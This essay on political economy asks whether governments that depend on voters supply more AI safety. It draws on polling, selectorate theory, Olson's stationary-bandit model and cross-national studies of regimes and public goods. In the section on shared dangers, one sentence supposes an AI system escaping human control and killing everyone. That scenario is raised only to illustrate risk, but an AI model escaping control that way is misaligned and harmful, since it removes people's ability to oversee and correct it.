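Nearly eight in ten voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent in a Fox News poll, but voters rank other issues higher. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in October 2026. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in November's exit polls, but not the most important issue.

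Voters also need someone to reward or punish. About four in ten Americans in the October poll trusted neither party on AI. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump, and the answer "about the same" was most common for AI regulation, at 24 percent. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI will choose based on other issues. Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28 percent would leave oversight to the technology industry, 26 percent to state governments, 24 percent to Congress and 11 percent to the president.

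Because public support is broad but shallow, politicians can act on AI safety but don't have to. Few voters would object if a president or governor required strict testing of frontier models, and few would punish one who did nothing, as long as other issues decide elections. This link between public demand for safety and government's supply of it is weaker than the argument for accountable government needs, though it could strengthen quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky, unpredictable or harmful to them personally prefer safety more strongly, so a serious accident might well turn a mild preference into a priority, but too late to prevent that accident.

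### When the American and Chinese publics agree

Even if Americans and Chinese wanted the same thing from AI policy and were equally keen on safety, the case for accountability would be no weaker, because public wishes have no effect on a government that can ignore them. Similar wishes would mainly make the two countries easier to compare. If one government supplied more safety, a difference in public demand could not explain it.

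Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American emphasis on innovation, company self-regulation and national rules is further from public preferences, even those of Americans, than either the European or the Chinese approach. China's approach at least matches its public's wish for government control. Elections have not yet brought American policy into line with what most Americans tell pollsters they want.

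The American and Chinese publics both want AI regulation, but they differ on the central question of whether safety should come before innovation. Only Americans clearly say it should. If the Chinese answers are sincere, a Chinese government that followed public opinion more closely would not necessarily be more cautious about AI, and might be less cautious. The premise that the public wants safety would then hold in some countries but fail in one of the two that matter most.

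The answers may not be sincere. People living under an unaccountable government have reason to be careful when a stranger asks about politics, and in China the cautious answer is to prefer government authority at the national level. Combining three features in each choice makes any one opinion less conspicuous, but it doesn't show whether a respondent is hiding one. It is harder to say which option caution would favor between safety and innovation, because the Chinese state promotes both.

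Even sincere answers depend on what people know. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic of the seven groups about AI, and optimists in every group put less weight on safety. Some of the Chinese optimism may come from AI's real benefits, and some from censorship that keeps the press from freely reporting its failures. If censorship does contribute, then unaccountable government partly causes the weak demand for safety in China, and a freer press might increase that demand.

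## How dependence on voters shapes the supply of public goods

A government can know that its people want protection from dangerous AI and still not provide it. Political economists explain such failures by looking at whose support a leader needs and what those supporters get in return. Their models usually assume that elected and unelected leaders are equally selfish, so any difference in what they supply comes from institutions rather than character.

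### Public goods or private rewards

The best-known account is selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of those people whose support keeps the leader in office. The same four political scientists expanded the theory in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

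In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules. Where two parties compete for seats in separate districts, half the votes in half the districts can be enough to win, so W may be only a quarter of the voters. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W its central committee. Elections don't guarantee a large coalition. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but he stayed in power through the Republican Guard and his own clan.

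Leaders can satisfy supporters with public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, or with private rewards that go only to chosen people, such as bribes, monopolies and government jobs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, which they prefer to the public good. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they would rather have the public good.

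Most policies mix public goods with private rewards. Many African governments have bought all their farmers' crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then handed out subsidised fertiliser, seed and loans. A higher price would have helped every farmer, whereas the government could direct the subsidies to its friends. Similarly, a programme for testing AI models would protect the public if the contracts went to the best testers, but would mostly reward supporters if they went to cronies.

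A simplified formula, which is not the one in the original papers, shows how the amount of a public good depends on W. Let x be the amount supplied, p the price of a unit and R the leader's budget. Each supporter's benefit is

a·ln(x) + (R − p·x)/W

The term a·ln(x) is the value of the public good to one person, where a measures how much that person cares about it. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The rest of the formula is the supporter's equal share of the remaining money.

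An extra unit of the public good is worth a/x to each supporter and reduces each one's rewards by p/W. The leader pleases them most by adding units until those two amounts are equal, which gives x = aW/p. Spending on the public good, p·x, is then aW, so it rises in proportion to the size of the coalition, W, until it uses up the budget.

Suppose the budget is $1 million, a unit costs $1,000 and *a* is $50, so that each doubling of the supply is worth about $35 to each person.

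| | 100 supporters | 10,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the public good | 5 | 500 |
| Spending on the public good | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Share of the budget | 0.5 percent | 50 percent |
| Private reward for each supporter | $9,950 | $50 |

Both groups of supporters value the public good equally, but another unit costs each member of the small coalition $10 in lost rewards and each member of the large one only 10 cents. Once the coalition reaches 20,000 people, the whole budget goes to the public good, and expanding the coalition further changes nothing. The theory therefore predicts a big difference between a dictatorship and a broad democracy, but little difference among broad democracies.

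### Why supporters stay loyal

A supporter who deserts the leader for a challenger may get nothing if the challenger wins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that nobody knows in advance whom a new leader will want to keep close, so each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. They call the resulting attachment to the current leader a norm of loyalty, which is strong when W/S is small. For example, because the Soviet Communists abolished the aristocracy and let people of any background rise to high office, Stalin could replace his subordinates more easily than a tsar could replace his nobles. Stalin's subordinates therefore had good reason to be submissive.

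In lecture slides from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a government decides whether to buy a public good that costs p and is worth 1 to every citizen. The leader buys it only if p is less than W. A challenger promises it if p is less than S, because people who are unsure of a private reward put more weight on benefits that reach everyone.

For example, in a country of 10 million people with a budget of 10 million, a public good that costs 1 million and gives each person a benefit of 1 is worth ten times its cost. If the selectorate has 5 million members, a challenger can offer each of them an expected benefit of 2.8, with 1 coming from the public good and 1.8 from the chance of a share in the remaining 9 million. The leader has to match that offer, but only for her own supporters.

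| | Democracy | Autocracy with a mass party | Junta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning coalition (W) | 3 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Selectorate (S) | 5 million | 5 million | 200,000 |
| Chance of a place in a new coalition (W/S) | 60 percent | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| Does the leader supply the public good? | Yes | No | No |
| What the leader must spend | 6.4 million | 0.28 million | 5 million |
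| What the leader can keep | 3.6 million | 9.72 million | 5 million |

The leader of the mass party keeps 97 percent of the budget and withholds a good worth ten times its cost. Her challenger promises to supply it but still loses, because the leader's supporters do slightly better by staying with her. In the junta, supporters have an even chance of a place under the next leader, so the current leader has to give them half the budget, all of it as private rewards. Weaker loyalty makes a leader more generous to her coalition, but it doesn't help people outside the coalition unless the coalition is also large.

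### A ruler's own stake in the country

Even a ruler who needs nobody's support has some reason to supply public goods. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, recalls an Italian villager who favoured monarchy because a king owns the country and, like a homeowner, repairs the wiring. Olson partly agrees. He compares an autocrat to a "stationary bandit", who takes a regular share of people's income instead of robbing them once and leaving. Such a ruler gains when his subjects prosper, and Olson calls this stake in the whole country's income an encompassing interest.

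A ruler's share of national income determines how much he will spend on public goods. If he receives a share s of any increase in national income and pays for public goods out of his own revenue, spending another dollar is worthwhile to him only if it raises national income by at least 1/s dollars. An autocrat who takes a third of national income therefore stops spending when another dollar would raise it by less than $3, although the country would gain from further spending as long as each additional dollar raised national income by more than $1.

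Olson applies the same rule to a ruling majority. Suppose its members earn three fifths of national income in the market and use taxes to transfer another fifth to themselves. Their share is four fifths, so they stop spending on the public good when the last dollar raises national income by $1.25. A $1 billion project that raised national income by $2 billion would bring this majority $1.6 billion and the autocrat about $670 million, so only the majority would approve it. Both would reject a $1 billion project that raised national income by $1.1 billion. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority with a large enough share of market income takes no transfers. They call such a majority "super-encompassing", and it supplies the amount of the public good that is best for the whole society.

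These results depend on who pays for the public good. An autocrat who receives a fixed fraction of society's total gain would supply the ideal amount if he also paid the same fraction of the cost. In Olson's arithmetic he pays the full cost and gets a third of the benefit, so he stops too early. Persico (2021), in *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, nevertheless reads McGuire and Olson as saying that the autocrat supplies the ideal amount, because he receives a fixed fraction of the gain. McGuire (2015), in *Invesment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, argues that heavy taxes can shrink an economy so much that an autocrat invests more than a democracy would in things like roads and education, to recover some of the lost revenue. McGuire treats real governments as mixtures of a selfish autocracy and an ideal democracy, which fits the idea that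 accountability is a matter of degree.

Under Olson's rule, an autocrat will pay for AI safety where accidents would hurt his revenue. An autocrat who collects a third of national income would spend up to $1 billion to prevent a power grid failure that would cost the economy $3 billion. He has much less reason to prevent harm to people who pay little tax. The source of his revenue also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that it helps determine whether a leader facing revolt provides more public goods or suppresses them.

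Democracies can also serve narrow interests. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's capacity to earn income. Such a group has reason to keep seeking favours until each dollar it gains costs society at least $100. By the same arithmetic, AI companies that accounted for 1 percent of national income would gain by blocking a safety rule that cost them $1 million, unless the rule saved the country more than $100 million. An elected government that depended on those companies for money or expertise might then do less for AI safety than an autocrat with a third of the economy.

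Autocrats don't always act on their stake in the country either. Olson himself notes that they spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, and that one who expects to lose power soon will seize whatever he can. An Independent Institute review of his last book objects more harshly, citing an estimate that governments killed 169 million of their own people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in wars with other states. A ruler who starves the peasants he taxes is acting against his own stake in the country. The encompassing interest is real, but fear, ideology or ambition can outweigh it, so it is a poor guarantee that a ruler will keep AI safe.

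### Elections as sanction and as selection

Elections can improve government in two ways. The threat of removal gives politicians a reason to work hard (sanctioning), and voters can put more careful or more capable people in office (selection). The political scientist James Fearon drew this distinction in a 1999 essay on electoral accountability. He argued that once politicians differ in quality, a forward-looking voter should choose the better candidate and treat past performance as evidence of who that is. The economist Timothy Besley has similarly argued that economists paid too much attention to politicians' incentives and too little to who gets elected.

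Both routes depend on what voters can observe, and rare disasters make observation difficult. Suppose a president values another term at 100 and puts the trouble of running an AI safety programme at 5. The programme would cut the chance of a serious accident during her term from 4 percent to 1 percent. If voters will re-elect her unless an accident happens, the programme raises her chance of re-election by only 3 percentage points, which is worth 3 to her, so she won't run it. But if voters can see whether the programme exists, and neglecting it would lower her chance of re-election by another 3 points, the programme is worth 6 to her and she will run it.

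Voters face the same difficulty in selecting careful candidates. Suppose half of all candidates are careful, with a 1 percent chance of an accident in each term, and half are careless, with a 4 percent chance. After one term without an accident, the probability that the president is careful rises from 50 percent to about 51 percent. After an accident, it falls to 20 percent. A term without an accident is therefore very weak evidence that a president is careful, and voters get strong evidence only once an accident has happened.

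Voters therefore need to know about precautions as well as outcomes: whether developers passed independent tests, inspectors have enough staff, and officials acted on warnings. They also need to know who was responsible, which is hard when a company, a state and a federal agency can each blame the others. Even if voters have this information, they may not pay attention to it when nothing has gone wrong.

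Persico describes a model by Besley and Kudamatsu in which the public good costs no money, so a leader who fails to provide it shows voters what kind of leader she is. Requiring companies to report AI accidents is close to this case because it costs the treasury little. A politician who opposes such a rule tells voters more about her priorities than one who declines to spend billions. However, a careless politician who understands this may support the reporting rule and neglect expensive work that voters can't see.

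### Dangers that rulers share and dangers they escape

The effect of accountability depends heavily on who would be hurt. An AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone would kill the ruler and his supporters too, but faulty facial recognition that sent innocent people to prison might never affect anyone close to him.

The formula for the supply of public goods can represent both cases if a, the value people put on protection, varies with the danger. In the table, the budget is again $1 million, and a is $10,000 for a danger that would kill everyone. For the more limited danger, a is $200 for the people at risk and zero for everyone else. Three in ten members of the large coalition are at risk, and nobody in the small coalition is. All these figures are illustrative.

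| Share of the budget that goes on protection | 100 supporters | 10,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary public good, as before | 0.5 percent | 50 percent |
| Protection from a danger that would kill everyone, including the ruler | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Protection from a danger to people outside the small coalition | 0 | 60 percent |

Both leaders spend all they can on the shared danger, so the difference between the regimes disappears. Some risk to the ruler isn't enough to make this happen. If a were $2,000, the leader with the small coalition would spend a fifth of the budget on protection, while the leader with the large one would still spend all of it. Real governments have other needs and would never spend everything on one danger, but any government would prioritize a danger that seemed likely enough to kill its leaders.

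The difference between the two leaders is larger when the danger is limited. The leader of the small coalition spends nothing on protection, while the leader of the large one has 3,000 supporters who want it. Olson's model gives a similar result, because an autocrat counts only a third of the income his subjects lose but gives full weight to his own survival.

Democracy doesn't protect everyone at home, since a majority can leave out a small minority. Leaders who ignore minorities still take some risk, because minorities, unlike foreigners, can join a challenger's coalition.

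For dangers that threaten everyone, the ruler's estimate of the odds matters more than the size of his coalition, because the value a depends on how likely people think the disaster is. Suppose an autocrat and his 100 supporters put a at $10,000, while an elected leader and her 10,000 supporters think the disaster is a thousand times less likely, so their a is $10. The autocrat spends the whole budget and the elected leader spends a tenth of it. Dependence on voters replaces the ruler's estimate with theirs, which may be no more accurate. But an autocracy can make everyone's safety depend on the judgement of one person whom nobody dares to contradict.

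Even a ruler who judges the odds correctly may take a risk that his people would refuse. If an AI system added 1 percentage point to the chance that everyone died but cut his chance of being overthrown and killed by 5 points, it would make him safer and everyone else less safe. An elected leader has less to gain from such a gamble because losing office rarely puts her life at risk. A ruler may also believe that a disaster would threaten other people but not him, for instance because he could wait out an engineered pandemic in a shelter with the first doses of a vaccine. Accountability can therefore still matter for catastrophes, though for a different reason than it does for ordinary public goods.

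### Elites who can remove a ruler

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks disputes selectorate theory's assumption that the people around an autocrat may lose their position when he falls. She argues that senior officials often have power of their own, or owe their rank to seniority and competence, so they would keep their positions under a new leader and can punish the current one for failing. She also argues that different kinds of autocracy produce leaders who see the world differently, whereas the theory assumes that everyone sees it alike.

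This is a good reason not to treat all autocracies as one type. A party leader whose colleagues could dismiss him after an AI disaster has more reason to be careful than the head of a personalist regime, in which one person holds power and no institution can restrain him. Weeks's point about perception is especially relevant to AI because estimates of the odds matter so much for shared dangers. A committee of experienced officials might be more likely to correct a leader's mistake than a circle of frightened relatives.

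But her objection gives less reason to expect protection for people outside the elite. Like the members of the junta, supporters who are confident of keeping their places can demand more from the leader, but they will still prefer private rewards to a public good that costs more than it is worth to them as a group. An independent elite is likely to punish a ruler for dangers that reach its own members. It has no similar reason to punish him when an AI system harms villagers or prisoners, unless their anger threatens the regime.

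### When voters prefer transfers or growth

A large coalition may also want things other than public goods. Olson observed that a candidate needs only a majority, and can try to buy one by taxing everyone and giving the money to that majority. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the original selectorate theory predicts public goods only because of a few modelling choices that its basic assumptions don't justify. They think leaders with large coalitions may be more likely to provide club goods, which exclude outsiders.

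Persico's model suggests why secret ballots could encourage politicians to favour some voters over others. It compares regimes by how many citizens can help remove the leader, how hard it is for them to support a challenger, and how well they are protected if they back the loser. When backing the loser is dangerous, people try to support the politician they expect others to support, and politicians do best by treating everyone with political influence equally. If voters are fully protected, each can support whoever offers them the most personally, so politicians gain by favouring some over others. Persico concludes that democracies with this protection are worse at supplying goods that benefit everyone equally, and that a repressive regime can supply basic healthcare or education if broad sections of the population could bring it down.

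Protection from a worldwide catastrophe benefits people about equally, so this result counts against the democratic case. But Persico's successful autocracies still depend on many people, which supports the idea that leaders serve those who can remove them, even if elections aren't the only way to do so.

Transfers also have a limit as a way of winning votes. Suppose a government could spend its budget of $100 per person on AI safety measures worth $150 to each person. A rival could win by promising the whole budget to 51 percent of voters, who would get about $196 each. If the safety measures were worth $250 to each person, no such promise could beat them. Vote-buying therefore threatens only measures worth up to about twice their cost, provided that voters recognise their value.

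Growth is a harder case because, like safety, it can benefit nearly everyone and so appeals to a large coalition. Suppose people value growth three times as much as safety, with a at $150 for growth and $50 for safety. A leader with 100 supporters spends $15,000 on growth and $5,000 on safety. A leader with 10,000 supporters would like to spend more than the $1 million available, so she divides it in the same proportion, with $750,000 for growth and $250,000 for safety. Safety still gets fifty times as much as under the small coalition.

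That answers the objection if growth and safety compete only for money. In AI they often conflict more directly, because faster development can create the danger that safety work is meant to prevent. If voters care more about growth, a leader who serves them faithfully could spend fifty times as much on safety and still leave them at greater risk.

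## What comparisons of democracies and autocracies have found

If leaders who depend on many people supply more public goods, their countries should have lower death rates and better schools, water supplies and roads. Political scientists and economists have compared these across regimes since the 1970s. AI safety is too new for a similar comparison, so the case for accountable government has to rest partly on evidence about other goods, some of which resemble AI safety more than others.

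### How researchers score governments

Some researchers count a country as a democracy if voters choose the legislature in multiparty elections and either voters or the legislature chooses the chief executive. Others combine many ratings, often by experts, into a score. The Polity index, for example, runs from −10 for complete autocracy to 10 for complete democracy.

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared eight ways of classifying countries as democracies or autocracies. Under five of them, a change from democracy to autocracy reduced income per person by 0.5 to 0.8 percent in the first year. Under the other three, it had no clear effect. Hybrid regimes, which combine opposition parties and partly competitive elections with authoritarian rule, are especially hard to classify. Researchers usually count them as autocracies, but under some classifications the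 income loss is smaller without them.

Even with perfect scores, the comparison would be difficult because democracies tend to be richer, and people in richer countries are healthier whoever governs them. Researchers therefore compare countries with similar incomes, or compare each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as geography. They also have to allow for worldwide progress. Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, notes that average infant mortality fell by almost half between 1970 and 2000, largely because cheap health measures spread. Democracy was spreading in the same years, so researchers who ignore the worldwide trend will attribute its effects to democracy.

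Differences in state capacity, a government's ability to collect taxes and carry out its decisions, also complicate the comparison. A dictatorship with an efficient civil service may vaccinate more children than a democracy without one. In data from up to 153 countries, democracy and state capacity each improved school enrolment and infant survival, but they partly substituted for each other, so countries with both gained less than the sum of the two separate effects.

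Autocracies also control their own statistics. Cuba reports a lower infant mortality rate than the United States. Tudor (2025), in *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do*, notes that Cuba's ratio of late foetal deaths to newborn deaths is nearly double the highest ratio in the other countries surveyed. That would happen if doctors under political pressure recorded some newborn deaths as stillbirths.

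### Longer lives and more schooling

Much of this research uses infant mortality, the number of babies per thousand births who die before their first birthday. It is a useful measure of public services because it reflects clean water, sanitation, food and medical care, and because most of these deaths occur in the poorest families.

In 2000, Adam Przeworski and colleagues put the gap in infant deaths between dictatorships and democracies at 10.3 per thousand. The political scientists David Lake and Matthew Baum estimated a year later that a change from complete autocracy to complete democracy would save five infants per thousand. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Infant Mortality Revisited* (2003) repeated an earlier comparison with data for 1990 to 1997 and again found fewer infant deaths in democracies, though by a smaller margin, which Ross gives as 4.6 per thousand. Tudor reviewed more than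 fifty recent statistical studies of health and reports an overwhelming consensus that democracies are better at preventing early death. She cites a global comparison for 1962 to 2002 that found a gap of 17 infants per thousand. These estimates range from 4.6 to 17 per thousand, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

Research that follows the same mothers over time is more convincing, because comparing siblings removes many of the differences between countries that could otherwise explain the result. Tudor reports that in sub-Saharan Africa, babies born after multiparty elections produced a new leader were less likely to die than their older siblings had been. Infant mortality did not change where the existing leader won. This suggests that elections reduce infant deaths only when leaders face a real chance of losing. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026), in *Democracy Reduces Inequality*,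 also compared children within African families, and found that democratisation helped the most vulnerable infants most.

Adults seem to benefit from democracy too. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) thought that broad measures such as life expectancy had produced contradictory results, so in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* they examined particular causes of death in 170 countries between 1980 and 2016. Tudor, summarizing research on those years, reports that each extra point on a scale of democratic history cut deaths from a range of noncommunicable diseases by 2 percent.

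The evidence on schooling is similar. Tudor reports that moving from the least to the most democratic category adds 1.3 years of schooling on average. Fifteen to twenty years after a country becomes democratic, its secondary enrolment is almost 70 percent higher than if it had remained an autocracy. But children don't consistently learn more. One explanation is that parents can more easily see whether a school exists than judge its teaching, so politicians gain more from opening schools than from improving them. An elected government could likewise open an AI testing institute and neglect the quality of its tests.

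Some comparisons cover a wider range of services. The economist Robert Deacon found in 2009 that democracies were better at providing roads, safe water, sanitation and education, according to *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025). *Public Good Provision by Dictatorships*, a survey of the early research, concluded that dictatorships provide much lower levels of public goods than otherwise similar democracies, but acknowledged that the findings were far from unanimous.

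### The missing autocracies

Ross argues that much of the early evidence came from a biased sample. The usual statistical methods drop a country when any of its figures is missing, and the dropped countries were mostly autocracies. In 2000 the world had 168 states with more than 200,000 people, but Lake and Baum's analysis of infant mortality covered only 78. Przeworski and colleagues used about a third of the possible observations.

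Leaving out autocracies with little data made autocracy look worse than it was, because those states were the more successful ones. Ross found that the 26 authoritarian states with the least data cut child mortality by 47 percent between 1970 and 2000, while the 54 with more data cut it by 39 percent. He suggests that poor autocracies such as Zambia and Niger had to publish figures to get help from the International Monetary Fund and similar bodies, whereas Saudi Arabia, Libya and Cuba needed less help and could publish less.

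Ross estimated the missing figures statistically so that he could include all 168 states, and he adjusted for worldwide trends and lasting differences between countries. A country's Polity score had a statistically significant effect on infant or child mortality in only one of 15 tests, about as many as chance would produce. In that test, a change from complete autocracy to complete democracy reduced child mortality by only 0.2 deaths per thousand a year, a tenth of the average worldwide decline. In a simple comparison of 44 countries that became democratic between 1970 and 1999, infant mortality fell by 10.7 percent in the five years before the change and by 7.4 percent in the five years after it.

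Ross's method also has weaknesses. Comparing a country with its own past makes it harder, as he acknowledges, to detect the effect of anything that changes slowly, and political institutions often change slowly. He tried to deal with this by counting how many years each country had been democratic, but again found no effect. His estimates for the missing figures also depend on patterns in the countries that did report.

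He accepts that democracies spend more on health and education. To explain why no more children survive, he suggests that the money may go to middle-class families who would otherwise have paid for these services themselves. Ho and colleagues found that the most vulnerable infants gained most, which counts against this explanation, at least in Africa. Still, a government could waste money on AI safety in the same way, by paying for work that companies would have done anyway to improve their products.

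The results also depend on which other variables a researcher controls for. Seven possible control variables make 21 possible pairs, and a researcher may be tempted to report the pair that gives the clearest result. Tests rerun with many such choices of controls show no systematic association between democracy and a range of health and education outcomes.

An average can also hide large differences between countries. Fewer children died after democratisation in 21 of 61 countries, more died in eight, and there was no measurable change in the other 32. Democratisation usually helped in Europe, helped or made no difference in Africa and Asia, and made no difference or did harm in Latin America.

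Research on water supply suggests one reason for such differences. *Democracy and public goods revisited* covers 140 states from 2000 to 2015 and finds that access to basic water varies little with the national regime after accounting for economic development. In poor states, however, access is better where local elections are free and competitive, and the benefit grows the longer local democracy has lasted. Since local authorities often supply water, voters may get better service when they can remove the officials responsible for it. National elections give voters much less control over a town's water department, or over an AI safety agency that few of them know about.

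Democracy probably saves some lives. The sibling comparisons support this without relying on national statistics, the weakest part of the older research. But the effect is smaller and less dependable than the early estimates implied.

### Personal rule and party rule

Autocracies differ from one another more than democracies do. Blattman and colleagues separate personalist regimes, such as Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, from institutionalised ones, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party and Singapore. In institutionalised autocracies, a party, a military command or a legislature limits the leader. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise have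 been.

Blattman and colleagues tested whether the regimes caused the difference, adjusting for each country's lasting characteristics, worldwide shocks and recent changes in income. In three of their seven main tests, a change from democracy to personalist autocracy reduced income by about 1 percent in the first year. The other four showed no clear loss. The tests differ because researchers disagree about which regimes are personalist. Six measures are broadly consistent for Augusto Pinochet's Chile, for example, but conflict for China under Mao.

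None of the seven tests found a clear difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, but that doesn't prove that the two perform equally well. In the first test, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.6 percent of income in the first year to a gain of 0.7 percent. The average loss for all autocracies under the same classification was also about 0.6 percent, so the test can't quite rule out that institutionalised autocracies lose just as much.

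Growth and safety can conflict in AI, so Blattman and colleagues' findings on the causes of slow growth are more relevant than the growth rates themselves. Depending on how they measured personalism, personalist regimes had either less private investment and more riots, or lower school enrolment, higher child mortality and more civil war. These findings fit the theory that leaders who rely on few supporters neglect public goods, and support Weeks's argument that it matters whether an autocrat's colleagues can restrain him.

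Evidence on leaders' deaths suggests the same. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, cited by Millemaci and colleagues, found in 2005 that a country's economic growth changed after an autocrat died in office, but not after a democratic leader did. The change was larger where the autocrat had faced few constraints. Because nobody chose when these leaders died, the result is good evidence that autocracies depend more than democracies do on who is in charge. An unconstrained ruler who cared about AI safety could do a great deal for it, but a successor could reverse all of that work.

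Elections within autocracies might also make rulers more responsive, but the evidence conflicts. *Electoral Authoritarianism and Human Development* (2019) finds that autocracies with multiparty legislative elections do better than other autocracies on infant mortality, literacy and equal schooling for girls and boys. *When Authoritarian Regimes Provide Public Goods* (2026), a study of 95 regimes between 1970 and 2015, finds that introducing party competition generally goes with governments providing fewer public goods. It finds the opposite where state capacity is high, in roughly the top quarter of regimes. The results may differ partly because the first study measures health and schooling, while the second measures how governments divide their budgets.

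### Do autocrats plan further ahead?

Supporters of guardianship argue that leaders who don't face elections can plan for the long term. Millemaci and colleagues tested this with an index of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. The index combines six ratings from V-Dem, a large database on political systems. Three concern whether leaders give reasons for their decisions, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The others concern whether spending goes to public goods rather than favoured groups, and whether everyone gets good basic schooling and healthcare.

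Democracies scored higher than autocracies in every decade, by more than 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Singapore was the only autocracy among the top twenty countries for 2010 to 2019, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the bottom twenty.

The way the index is built partly favours democracies, because a government that has to answer its critics will usually give more reasons and respect more counterarguments, whether or not it plans further ahead. But democracies also score much higher on the three ratings for spending, schooling and healthcare. The table shows how often an autocracy picked at random from any decade would score higher than a democracy picked in the same way. These figures are calculated from the averages and spreads that Millemaci and colleagues report, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, or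 bell curve.

| Chance that a random autocracy does better | All countries | Without high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 40 percent | 38 percent |
| Spending on public goods rather than favoured groups | 15 percent | 22 percent |
| Good basic schooling for everyone | 17 percent | 28 percent |
| Good basic healthcare for everyone | 12 percent | 20 percent |

Autocracies often grow faster than democracies but outperform them much less often on the other measures. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth in some autocracies probably comes from the regime's self-interest rather than unusual concern for its people. A ruler can want growth because it pays for his army and keeps him popular, while caring little about widely shared benefits. An autocracy's success at building an AI industry would therefore be weak evidence that it will also make AI safe.

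### Vaccines, pollution and potholes

Preventive services are a closer comparison with AI safety because their success is hard to see, but the evidence for a democratic advantage in them is weaker. Tudor notes that democracies do no better at immunisation coverage or preventing diarrhoea, although both save children's lives. So a government can respond to voters' concern about child deaths without being better at every kind of prevention.

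In Deacon's comparison, dictatorships lagged far behind democracies in pollution control, schooling and sanitation. Pollution control resembles AI regulation because both make companies bear the cost of protecting other people. But people can often see or smell pollution before it becomes a disaster, which gives voters a reason to complain early, whereas they get no such warning of a dangerous ability hidden in an AI model.

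Road maintenance is another form of prevention, and some democracies do it badly. Saiz (2002), in *Democracy to the Road*, compared paved roads in about 70 developing countries in the 1980s. A change from complete dictatorship to complete democracy was associated with a 14 percent increase in the share of roads in poor condition. The association remained after Saiz controlled for income, climate, terrain and political instability. Costa Rica, Central America's richest country and a stable democracy, had 55 percent of its roads in poor condition in 1996, compared with 30 percent in Guatemala.

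Deacon's finding that democracies provide roads better may not contradict this, because a country can have many roads and maintain them poorly. In Saiz's sample, complete democracies had paved networks about 40 percent longer than complete dictatorships, though the difference was not statistically significant. But networks grew more slowly after countries became more democratic.

Saiz suggested that politicians facing elections may prefer new construction, which voters notice, to maintenance, which prevents problems that voters would only notice later. That explanation would be a bad sign for AI safety. He also considered whether dictators waste money on showpiece roads and whether democracies spend more on welfare instead. But his evidence supported only the explanation that dictators want good roads for moving troops. If that is right, democracies' worse roads are weak evidence about how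 elections affect prevention in general, but they suggest that an autocrat will pay for upkeep when his own security depends on it.

Pandemics resemble AI risks in some ways, since they are rare, dangerous and international. Millemaci and colleagues note that some early analysts thought autocracies had managed Covid-19 better, but that later research often found better outcomes in open societies, at least where people trusted their government. This evidence is less relevant to AI safety because it concerns the response to a disaster already under way, when everyone could see the danger, while AI safety depends more on acting beforehand.

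### From many countries to a few AI powers

These studies compare large numbers of countries, many of them poor, but frontier AI depends mainly on the United States and China. An average difference between regimes is weak evidence about any two countries. Democracies clearly lead on spending for public goods, but according to the table, a random autocracy still has a 15 percent chance of doing better, and the odds for a particular autocracy can be much higher. Tudor finds that well-organised party regimes grow fastest among autocracies and that powerful single-party states often spend heavily on healthcare, so a study dominated by weak personal dictatorships may underestimate what China can do.

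It is also uncertain how much longer China will remain an institutionalised regime. Blattman and colleagues' data end in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping became party leader, and they name him and Vladimir Putin as rulers who have systematically removed checks on their power. If they are right, the favourable results for institutionalised autocracies apply less well to China now than they did in the past.

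Tudor reports that democracies with powerful landowners, including Guatemala and Paraguay, provide less education than the average autocracy, because landowners want to keep farm labour cheap. AI companies have a similar motive to oppose safety rules that raise their costs, and could likewise lead an elected government to do less on safety.

The comparison with AI safety is weaker still because nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliably safe. Governments have known for decades how to vaccinate children and clean water, so the main question in these studies is whether they choose to. A government that wants safe AI can fund research but can't guarantee that it succeeds. The worldwide fall in infant mortality suggests that cheap solutions can spread to countries with very different governments. AI safety might spread the same way if the methods turn out to be cheap and their discoverers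 publish them.

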